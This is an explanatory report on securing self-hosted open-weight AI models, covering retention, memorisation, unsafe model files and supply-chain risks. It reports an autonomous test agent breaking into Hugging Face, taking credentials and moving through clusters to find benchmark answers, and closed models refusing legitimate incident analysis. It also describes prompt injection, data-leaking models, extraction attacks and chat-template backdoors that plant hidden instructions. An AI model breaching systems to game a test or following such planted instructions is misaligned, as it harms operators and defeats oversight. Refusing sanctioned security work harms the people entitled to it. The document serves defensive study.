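# Securing open-weight AI models that companies run themselves

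## What a company runs when it hosts an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are available for anyone to download and run. A large language model has billions of weights, which together with a little code determine what text it is likely to produce after a given input. Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, gpt-oss from OpenAI and the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi are all open-weight models. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and sells access to a service that runs them.

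A company self-hosts a model when it runs the weights on machines it controls, either in its own building or in a cloud provider's data centre. The weights are one part of a system, and the company has to assemble and defend all of it.

### Open weights and open source

An open-source model comes with more than an open-weight one, though people use the two terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. According to the newsletter essay *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI*, it requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that they have access to "the preferred form for modification". For a language model, that form includes the training code and information about the training data as well as the weights.

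Few releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. Exceptions elsewhere include some versions of OLMo and Nemotron, but the *Primer* advises checking the exact release because files and licences differ between versions of one family. Some licences also limit commercial use, as Gillin (2026) notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*.

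For a security reviewer, the most important thing missing is the training data. A company that has only the weights can run, probe and alter the model, but it cannot check what data the model was trained on, and nobody can read billions of weights the way an auditor reads source code.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks an internal assistant how much notice the company must give to end its courier contract, and wants a draft of the letter.

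The question first reaches the harness, the software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. If the company has connected the harness to its staff login system, the harness checks who is asking. It then builds the prompt from the company's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, a description of each available tool and the question. Mozilla describes the harness as the layer that controls what an AI system can see, remember and do, and reports that changing it can affect performance more than switching the model.

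The weights contain nothing about the courier contract, so the harness has to find it, a step called retrieval. In a common design, the company has already split its documents into passages and used a small embedding model to turn each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness converts the question in the same way, then scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector *d* and the question's vector *q*, q·d / (|q||d|). It pastes the few best-scoring passages into the prompt. If the index doesn't carry over the permissions on the original documents, an employee can receive text from a file they have no right to open.

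Next the harness sends the prompt over the network to the inference server, the program that runs the model and answers requests. vLLM and Ollama are widely used examples. When the server starts, it copies the model's weights from disk into the memory of one or more graphics processors. When a prompt arrives, the server splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The server picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model retains nothing between requests, and it cannot open a file or send an email on its own.

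Tools supply that ability. Instead of answering, the model may produce a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, for instance a contract search with the courier's supplier number. The harness recognises the text, runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the server. A model connected to tools is an agent. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of traffic through a service that routes requests to many models, found that agent conversations averaged 112 turns in October 2026, and 80% of requests included a tool. The average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human user's request, largely because agents resend earlier instructions, files and tool results at each step. One confidential contract may therefore pass through the server dozens of times in a single task.

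The harness returns the draft letter and logs the question, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the answer. Investigators need this record after an incident, but it also contains another copy of the contract text. The inference server and the document index may keep their own logs.

The company downloads a repository, which usually holds more than weights. The *Primer* lists documentation, configuration files, templates that shape how the model uses tools, and sometimes Python code that runs when the model loads. Some weight formats can also carry executable code. The *Primer* advises companies to decide whether to trust the exact version of each component and the program that loads them, and never to trust or distrust "the model" as a whole.

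### Changed inputs and changed weights

The prompt in this example combines text from the company, the employee and the courier's contract, and the model receives it all as one run of tokens. If someone has hidden a sentence in the contract telling the assistant to email the company's price list to an outside address, the model may produce a tool call to send it. This attack is called prompt injection. It hides instructions in material a model reads, to make the model act against its user or operator. Closed and open-weight models are both vulnerable because neither kind has a dependable way to separate instructions from data.

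Whoever holds the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past support answers. Many teams train only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged.

Merging combines models that share an architecture. The simplest method averages their weights one by one, w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, where α sets how much the first model counts. Merging needs no further training, so hobbyists and companies can both do it cheaply.

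Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A common method gives a block of weights one shared scale *s* and replaces each weight *w* with a small whole number *q*, chosen so that s × q is close to w. Four bits allow only sixteen values of q, so nearly every weight ends up slightly wrong. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and a little over 50 at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on a company's hardware.

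All three methods produce a derivative model that can behave differently from the original in ways that ordinary use does not show. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks, as Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which even well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. A company that tests only how well its 4-bit copy answers questions would miss both problems.

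### Four places to run the model

A company can get the assistant's answers from a model in four arrangements.

- **A closed model through an API.** An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The company's harness sends prompts to the model's developer, or to a cloud provider that resells the model.
- **An open-weight model through someone else's API.** Prompts still leave the company, but the firm that runs the model may have had no part in making it. Several such hosts often compete to serve the same weights; OpenRouter counted 131 inference providers on its platform in 2026, up from 78.
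- **An open-weight model on rented cloud machines.** The company rents servers with graphics processors, installs an inference server and loads the weights itself. The cloud provider looks after the building, the hardware and the layer that separates one customer's machines from another's.
- **An open-weight model on the company's own hardware.** No outside firm need take part once the files have arrived.

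Self-hosting covers the last two. The table shows who normally supplies six controls in each arrangement, though contracts vary. Under every arrangement, the company also has to secure its own harness, documents and tools.

| Control | Closed model, API | Open-weight model, someone else's API | Open-weight model, rented cloud machines | Open-weight model, own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Vendor; the company can add more | Host, if it offers any; otherwise the company | Company | Company |
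| Abuse monitoring | Vendor | Host, as far as its terms provide | Company for use of the model; cloud provider for abuse of its machines | Company |
| Patching | Vendor, for model and servers | Host for servers; host or company for moving to a newer model | Cloud provider for hardware and the layer beneath the rented machine; company for the rest | Company |
| Access control | Vendor checks keys; company decides who gets them | Host checks keys; company decides who gets them | Company, using the cloud provider's identity tools | Company |
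| Logging | Vendor and company, each on its own side | Host and company, each on its own side | Company; cloud provider logs activity on the account | Company |
| Indemnity | Vendor, if the contract includes it | Host, if the contract includes it | Usually nobody, for the model's output | Usually nobody, unless the company buys a supported product |

The split follows from who operates the server. A closed model's developer generally serves it through an API it controls, which lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules, as Casper and colleagues explain. The developer can also undo a mistake, as OpenAI did when it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in that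 way, because copies were already on other people's machines.

Casper and colleagues worry mostly about people who download a model to misuse it and will switch off any filter that came with it. A company hosting an assistant for its staff wants the filter on and controls the machine, so an external filter is worth having. But an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, can still remove the filter, and no outside vendor is watching.

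The arrangement in the second column is the easiest to misjudge. Many hosts accept requests in the same format as the large closed-model vendors, so a team can switch from a closed model to a hosted open-weight one by changing an address and a model name. The team then loses the vendor's filters and monitoring, and the new host may not have equivalents.

Indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's legal costs and damages, for example if a copyright holder sues over a model's output. Several large vendors of closed models offer it to business customers, with conditions. Open-weight models are commonly released under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which provide the model "as is" and disclaim liability.

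### How widely companies use open-weight models

Published figures measure three different things: downloads, shares of traffic and production use.

Download counts are the least precise measure of how much companies use open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 3 million models, according to Gillin, and Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b alone at over 3 million downloads a month. These counts can overstate use, because an automated build system may download the same file every night, or understate it, because a bank may download the file once and copy it to a hundred servers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) similarly says that downloads and experiments long showed developers' interest but not whether it led to production use.

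Open-weight models' share of tokens, a measure of how much text they process, grew steeply in 2026. On OpenRouter, it rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) recorded a 29% share in June at Vercel, a web-hosting company that also routes AI requests. The share there was 56% in August, and by October it had passed 70% for the first time, heise online (2026) reported.

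Large companies appear to lag behind that. The software company Databricks publishes an index based on more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026). Open-weight models' share in that index rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports a lower share in *2026* (2026), with open-weight models at 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, and 4% of spending.

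Token counts are higher for models that do long, repetitive agent work, so a few heavy users can change them a great deal. They also leave out almost all self-hosting, because Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts, and OpenRouter and Vercel count tokens that pass through their own services.

Production use of open-weight models is lower than their token share suggests. In June, when they handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of the open-model users had them in production, compared with 63% of the closed-model users. This means about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open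 model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

Production rates for open models varied little with company size, from 53% to 57%, while those for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. SlashData concludes that money and expertise are not the obstacle, since large companies have more of both. That conclusion may be premature, because large companies also tend to have stricter compliance reviews and standing contracts with closed vendors, either of which could cancel out the advantage. Developers' complaints do point to operations, though. In Mozilla's breakdown, 27% named infrastructure costs, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance and updates, while 17% said the models were not good enough.

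Neither Vercel's figure nor the survey's separates companies that run the weights themselves from those that call a host's API. The number of self-hosting companies is therefore unknown, and the token figures are a poor way to estimate it.

### Why companies choose them

Cost is the most often cited reason for using open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they handled 56% of Vercel's tokens in August for 14% of estimated spending, which makes the average open-weight token about one-eighth the price of a closed one. However, these are API prices. A company with its own graphics processors pays for them even when they are idle, so its saving depends on keeping them in use.

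Customisation is a second reason. A company with the weights can fine-tune a small model for one narrow job and compress it to fit its machines. A third is independence from a supplier. A closed vendor can retire a model or change its behaviour on its own schedule, whereas weights on a company's disk stay as they are. Open weights also help customers of hosted models, who can respond to a price rise by switching to another host that serves the same model, if there is one. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its list prices for output between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026.

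Companies also adopt open-weight models to keep control of their data. Developers in Mozilla's survey ranked privacy and cost as their top reasons for choosing a model, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy and security among the causes of adoption. But when the investment firm a16z surveyed corporate technology chiefs about their plans for 2026, more than a third of the companies preferred closed models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* gives data security as one of their reasons, along with a shortage of in-house AI talent.

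## Does keeping the model in-house reduce data risk?

Self-hosting removes the risks of relying on an outside provider, but it doesn't prevent leaks inside the company, and it leaves the company with more servers and logs to protect. Data security can therefore be a sound reason for one company to self-host and for another to buy a closed model.

### Which risks change

When the purchasing assistant uses a closed model through an API, text from the courier contract goes to the provider's machines. The provider may keep a copy for weeks. An intruder could steal that copy, a court could order the provider to hand it over, and the provider could train a later model on it if its terms allow. The machines may also be in another country, and some laws let companies send personal data abroad only under certain conditions.

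None of this can happen on the company's own hardware, because no provider receives the text. On rented cloud machines, the model's developer is no longer involved, but the cloud provider is, so its location and legal duties still matter. In either case, a court can order the company to produce its own logs, but the company receives the order itself and can contest it.

Several risks are the same wherever the model runs. If the document index ignores permissions, a junior employee can get text from the salary file through the model. An insider with access to the logs can read them. An employee can forward an answer to a customer without noticing that it contains another customer's details. A model fine-tuned on company records may reproduce parts of them.

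Self-hosting also adds risks. The inference server holds prompts in memory and may log them, and some companies leave such servers open to the internet. The law firm Cooley says in *Unlocking the Weights* that a company hosting its own model must meet breach-notification rules without the help that a provider's data-processing terms might have given.

The security team may not know that a model exists. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) points out that any developer can install one on a virtual machine, whereas a managed service shows administrators which models are running and who can use them. A model that sorts support tickets might then process personal data with no one checking it. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells a product that finds such deployments, but the problem is plausible. Ollama's chief executive,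 Morgan (2026), says in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops.

### Whether local weights can send data to their maker

An inference server does arithmetic on the weights and the prompt, which doesn't require a network connection. When a company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server, DeepSeek therefore receives no data. Prompts typed into DeepSeek's app or sent to its API do go to DeepSeek. A company can test this by disconnecting the server from the internet after downloading the files, and the model will answer as before.

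The software around the weights can open network connections. Python code in the downloaded repository may run when the model loads. An inference server or harness may send usage statistics or crash reports to its developers. A web search tool sends its query to a search company, and that query may include a client's name. OpenAI warns its API customers that outside tool servers apply their own retention policies to the data they receive, and the same is true of tools connected to a local model.

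Palo Alto Networks also warns of models built to leak data while they run. Such a model can encode confidential data in its text or produce a tool call to email a file, but the data leaks only if someone outside receives the text or the harness carries out the call. A company running the model can block outgoing network traffic (egress) from the inference server and let the harness reach only the outside addresses its tools need.

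### What the main providers keep

OpenAI and Microsoft promise not to train on business customers' prompts without permission. Google makes the same promise in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, and Anthropic does in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. For customers of these four companies, self-hosting removes a training risk that the contract already covers. Morgan notes that some services openly charge less in return for the right to train on customers' data.

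Retention varies more. Anthropic deletes most API prompts within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but it has a stricter rule for its strongest models, which it lists in *Covered Models*. Cloud companies that resell models set their own rules, including those in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The table shows the terms as of November 2026, except for Microsoft's, which date from May.

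| Service | What the provider keeps by default | How a customer gets zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days; flagged content for up to 2 years | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Temporary option for eligible customers, Fable only |
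| AWS (Amazon Bedrock) | All traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models, for up to 30 days | Request to AWS for OpenAI's models; Anthropic decides for Claude |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days | A Cloud Master Agreement ends this logging; other features need separate steps |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and recent GPT models | All prompts and responses for up to 30 days | Approval from the model's developer, if it offers any |
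| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of prompts and outputs when its systems detect signs of abuse | Microsoft's approval; automated checks may continue |

The providers keep prompts mainly to catch misuse. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic says its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, and that a small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag.

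"Zero retention" has exceptions. At OpenAI it covers only some API features, so uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning jobs stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice.

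A cloud provider's data terms can change within months. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Amazon Bedrock customers who wanted it had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days and allow human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported. By November, the prompts stayed with AWS and only AWS staff could review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Google Cloud tells its customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Because these statements conflict, a customer with confidential data should get written confirmation of whether Anthropic receives it.

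Some providers let a company enforce or check its choice about data retention. On Bedrock, an administrator can prevent anyone in the organisation from allowing retention, and requests to models that require it then fail. The setting applies to one region at a time, and regions left unconfigured use each model's default. Microsoft's customers can check a field called ContentLogging, which is set to "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off.

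Storage and processing can also take place in different countries, so a company that needs both in one country has to check each. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processes prompts locally in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's "Global" deployments may process a prompt anywhere the model runs, although stored data stays in the geography the customer chose.

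### How retention and breach risk combine

The longer prompts are stored, the more of them a breach can expose. Suppose a company sends *n* prompts a day, each stays in storage for *d* days, and the chance of a breach in a given year is *p*. If a breach exposes everything in storage at that moment, the expected number of exposed prompts per year is n × d × p.

Suppose a company sends a model 10,000 prompts a day, and whoever stores them has a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days holds 300,000 of them, so the expected exposure is 1,500 prompts a year. If the company runs the model in-house and keeps logs for a year, it holds 3.65 million prompts, and the expected exposure is 18,250. Keeping those logs for only seven days reduces it to 350. The table gives the results for other breach probabilities.

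| Yearly chance of a breach | Kept 7 days | Kept 30 days | Kept 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 300 | 3,650 |
| 0.5% | 350 | 1,500 | 18,250 |
| 2% | 1,400 | 6,000 | 73,000 |
| 5% | 3,500 | 15,000 | 182,500 |

If the breach probabilities are equal, keeping logs for less time exposes less data on average. Where the model runs matters more than how long logs are kept when the breach risks differ by a larger factor than the retention periods. If a provider has a 0.5% breach risk and keeps logs for 30 days, a company that keeps them for seven days has lower expected exposure as long as its own risk is below about 2.1% (0.5% × 30/7). At 5%, perhaps because nobody patches the server, its expected exposure is higher than the provider's despite its shorter retention. A company that keeps logs for a year would need a risk below about 0.04%, one-twelfth of the provider's, to have lower expected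 exposure.

This comparison understates the risk of using an API, because a company that uses one usually keeps its own logs as well. If it stores them for a year at the same 0.5% risk, its total expected exposure is 19,750 prompts. Moving the model in-house removes 1,500 of those, while cutting the company's own logs to seven days removes 17,900 and doesn't require moving the model. Investigators need records after an incident, so a reasonable compromise is to delete prompt text after a week and keep user names, times and the names of the tools called for longer.

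Zero retention reduces the provider's share of the formula to zero, but an intruder can also watch live traffic. In any of these arrangements, ten unnoticed days would expose another 100,000 prompts, which adds 500 a year to the expected loss at a 0.5% annual chance of a breach. These expected losses are averages over rare, large breaches. An expected loss of 1,500 prompts a year means no loss in most years and a loss of 300,000 about once every 200 years.

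The 0.5% figure is an assumption. Measuring whether self-hosting reduces risk would require comparing breach rates at similar companies, some that self-host and some that buy from a provider. Neither the providers' terms nor the academic studies of leakage compare the two arrangements directly. The terms give retention periods but no breach rates, and the studies measure what a model memorizes, regardless of where it runs.

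### What a fine-tuned model remembers

Deleting logs does not remove data that is in the model's weights. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make each next token of the training text more probable. If a personnel file in that text contains a phone number, the model is trained to predict the digits as well as the words around them. Anyone who can query the model may then be able to extract the number, and the model has no record of which employees are allowed to see it.

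Researchers have to distinguish details a model remembers from training from those it reads in the prompt or guesses correctly. To do this, *TRAP* (2026) fine-tuned models on made-up job-applicant files, then asked them to complete a detail from a file without showing them the file. It also trained a second model on a different half of the data, as a reference for what a model could guess without having seen the file.

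Ordinary fine-tuning causes leakage. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that it raised every reported measure of data extraction above that of the original model. An attacker who supplied about 2% of the fine-tuning examples raised these measures further, for every combination of model and dataset. This attack is a concern for companies that gather training examples from customers or contractors.

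It is less clear which data is most at risk. Earlier research reviewed in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models reproduce passages much more often when they are repeated in the training data, and that memorisation grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency was a poor predictor of memorisation for personal details that appeared only in the input part of the training examples. Both results may be true, because a name can recur in many different sentences without any passage being repeated. Removing duplicates is still worthwhile, but it doesn't make a training set safe.

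The risk also depends on model size, so a company cannot judge its own model's risk from tests of a different one. Fine-tuning increased the number of personal details that the researchers could extract from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. It did not do so consistently for models with 8 to 12 billion, although these larger models revealed more to begin with.

A company can run its own test, similar to the one in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and varied how often each target email appeared in the training data. They then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and counted a success only if it produced the exact digits.

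A test that always takes the model's most probable token can miss a record that may still appear when the server samples many answers. If each attempt has probability *q* of extracting the record, the chance of extracting it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At q = 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance, so a test should include repeated sampling.

Open weights also make it easier for an attacker to work out whether a text was in the training set. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) explains that a text was probably in the set if fine-tuning made it much more probable. The comparison is log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x), where *x* is the text. Anyone can download an open-weight base model and compute the second term. The first term requires token probabilities from the company's server. Many inference servers return these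 on request, so the company should turn this feature off for ordinary users.

Training methods such as Goldfish loss can reduce the problem. Goldfish loss leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the training target, so the model is never trained to reproduce the whole passage. This reduces word-for-word memorisation but carries no mathematical guarantee. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* describes a defence meant to provide one. For most companies, it is simpler to keep personal records out of fine-tuning and have the harness retrieve them, with a permission check each time. Someone can then delete a record from the index in a minute, whereas removing it reliably from the weights means training again without it.

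### The case for self-hosting

Self-hosting helps most when a company isn't allowed to share its data with an outside provider, or considers it too risky. Cooley calls it a meaningful benefit for organisations with trade secrets or data under sector-specific privacy rules. Anthropic heard much the same from more than 100 of its customers. Many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff are already cleared to see it. These companies also have to notify their own customers and amend contracts for each new vendor that stores such data.

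A company that self-hosts also doesn't depend on promises that a provider can revise. In June, Bedrock customers with zero retention had to choose between keeping it and using the newest Claude model. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw its temporary zero-retention option for Fable, and on Bedrock the option ends on December 31, 2026.

Availability is another argument, and the best-known evidence for it is an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's processing system to run code on one machine. Over a weekend, the agent collected several credentials, moved into several internal clusters and reached a limited set of internal datasets.

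Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct what the agent had done, and first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis produced a timeline, mapped the credentials the agent had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or credentials left its systems.

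Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused the work were Anthropic's. The intruder turned out to be an OpenAI test agent searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a benchmark.

Supporters of open models have slightly overstated what GLM-5.2 did. NVIDIA, which sells the processors on which companies run such models, credits it in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face describes using the model only for analysis, and says it contained the intrusion through ordinary measures such as closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

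The Hugging Face case shows that a closed provider's filters can block legitimate work in an emergency, and that an open-weight model was good enough to take over. But a single case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether an ordinary company, without Hugging Face's engineers and graphics processors, could have done the same. Closed providers also have ways to relax their filters. Google Cloud's terms mention a Cyber Verification Program for Claude, though a company would have to enrol before an attack for it to help. Hugging Face recommends that companies have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, which they can do while still using a closed model for everyday work.

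Data on a company's own machines can still be stolen. In this incident, the agent took credentials from infrastructure that Hugging Face ran itself.

### The case for a closed provider

The newest arrangements for closed models are meant to give companies much of the data control they would get from self-hosting. Anthropic plans to roll out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. Customers will be able to keep the monitoring logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems will check those logs for misuse and send alerts to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic designed the system with input from every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the type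 of an alert but never sees the prompts.

The prompts still pass through the provider's machines, so a company that forbids any outside processing can't use these systems. The customer is also responsible for the logs. A bank that keeps them for a year in its own account faces the same risk from storing them as a bank that hosts the model itself.

In return, the customer gets protection that few companies could build. Monitoring across sessions can reveal that someone is using a stolen API key, which no single request would show. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a security team on call around the clock, all year. Some vendors also provide indemnity. Cooley notes that self-hosted deployments may lack it, both for infringing outputs and for harmful or inaccurate ones.

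If a company already stores its documents with AWS, Google or Microsoft, using a model in the same cloud with zero retention may not expose them to any new party. Self-hosting would then add little privacy, and the company would have to staff the defence itself. Hugging Face's intruder was active over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A company that cannot arrange that for its own model server should hesitate to send its most sensitive prompts there.

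## Verifying model files before loading them

Some of the files a company downloads to run a model are programs. They run with the same access to files, passwords and the network as the software that loads them, so an attacker who alters one may take over the server before anyone sends the model a prompt. Other files cannot run code but still affect what the model writes.

### What each file can do

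Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and developers long used it to save model weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call Python functions chosen by the file's author, and loading the file runs them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier discoveries of pickle models that stole credentials or opened a connection that let an outsider type commands on the victim's machine. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked most such calls by default, but a program can turn the restriction off.

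A safetensors file contains no code for the loader to execute. Its header lists the number type and shape of each tensor (a named block of weights), and the numbers follow. The loader copies these numbers into memory. This protects only the weights file, and a repository usually contains other files.

Some models use a new design that standard software cannot build, so their makers supply Python files that define it. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs those files when the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code runs even if the weights are in the safetensors format. Siddiq and colleagues give the well-known DeepSeek-R1 as an example. They also found that some developers believed the option only let the library read descriptive data, and others confused it with pinning a model to one version.

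Tokenizers and adapters are mostly data. A tokenizer has a table that gives each token a number, and if someone swapped the entries for "approve" and "reject", the model would receive one word in place of the other. An adapter can change any of the model's behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists both among the parts that a supply-chain attacker can tamper with.

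A chat template converts a conversation into the single string of text that the model takes as input, with markers showing which parts come from the company, the user and the model. It is usually a small program with conditions and loops, and the inference server runs it on every request. Many quantised models come in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file.

| Part of the download | What an attacker could do with it | Does safetensors prevent this? |
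|---|---|---|
| Weights saved as pickle | Run code when the file loads | Yes, if the company loads the safetensors file and not a pickle copy beside it |
| Values of the weights | Plant hidden behaviour | No |
| Custom Python files | Run code when the model loads | No |
| Tokenizer | Change what the model receives; run code if it comes with custom Python | No |
| Adapter | Change behaviour; run code if saved as pickle | Only the pickle code |
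| Chat template | Add hidden instructions to prompts; run code if the server has a flaw | No |

### How much downloaded code looks dangerous

Siddiq and colleagues looked for custom loading code on five model-sharing platforms and found it in about 46,000 repositories. They also recorded what each platform had documented about checking uploads as of October 2025.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Checks on upload |
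|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automatic scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and exposed passwords |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | No scanning documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | No scanning documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No scanning documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of which never run when a model loads. The researchers traced function calls from the files the loader opens and kept the 67,009 files that loading could reach. They then ran three static analysers (Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep), which examine code without running it, and used a fourth tool, YARA, to search for known malware signatures.

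On Hugging Face, each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. Most of these findings are weak evidence of danger. Assert statements, which programmers routinely use to check assumptions, made up 78% of Bandit's findings. Almost all of CodeQL's alerts concerned one theoretical timing attack, and 83% of YARA's matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Semgrep's results are more worrying because about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of saved data, the same problem that affects pickle. Semgrep flagged 1,691 Hugging Face repositories, less than 0.1% of all repositories on the site.

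These are weaknesses in code. The study did not confirm any of them as malware, but it couldn't rule malware out. Python programs can fetch new code or choose which function to call while they run, and an analyser that only reads the files may miss both. A model that nobody uses also counts as much as DeepSeek-R1 in these figures.

The researchers ran several of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, including PickleScan and the antivirus program ClamAV, and none reported a problem in the code that runs at loading. These tools mainly inspect saved model files, so a pass is little evidence that the Python code beside them is safe. None of the five platforms runs custom code in a comprehensive sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach.

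### Tampering with a chat template

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) that an attacker can add one by editing a model's chat template, without changing its weights. They edited the templates of eighteen models from seven families so that an ordinary phrase in a user's message made the template add a hidden instruction to the prompt. Each model then answered 500 questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase.

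In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were both present. With only one of them, average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal. A company that tested the model's accuracy without using the phrase would see nothing wrong.

The researchers also tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The altered template made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third model in 19%. Most of the prompt-injection defences they tried made little difference, because those defences guard against instructions in documents, tool results or tool descriptions, and the template adds its text elsewhere. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%,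 but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

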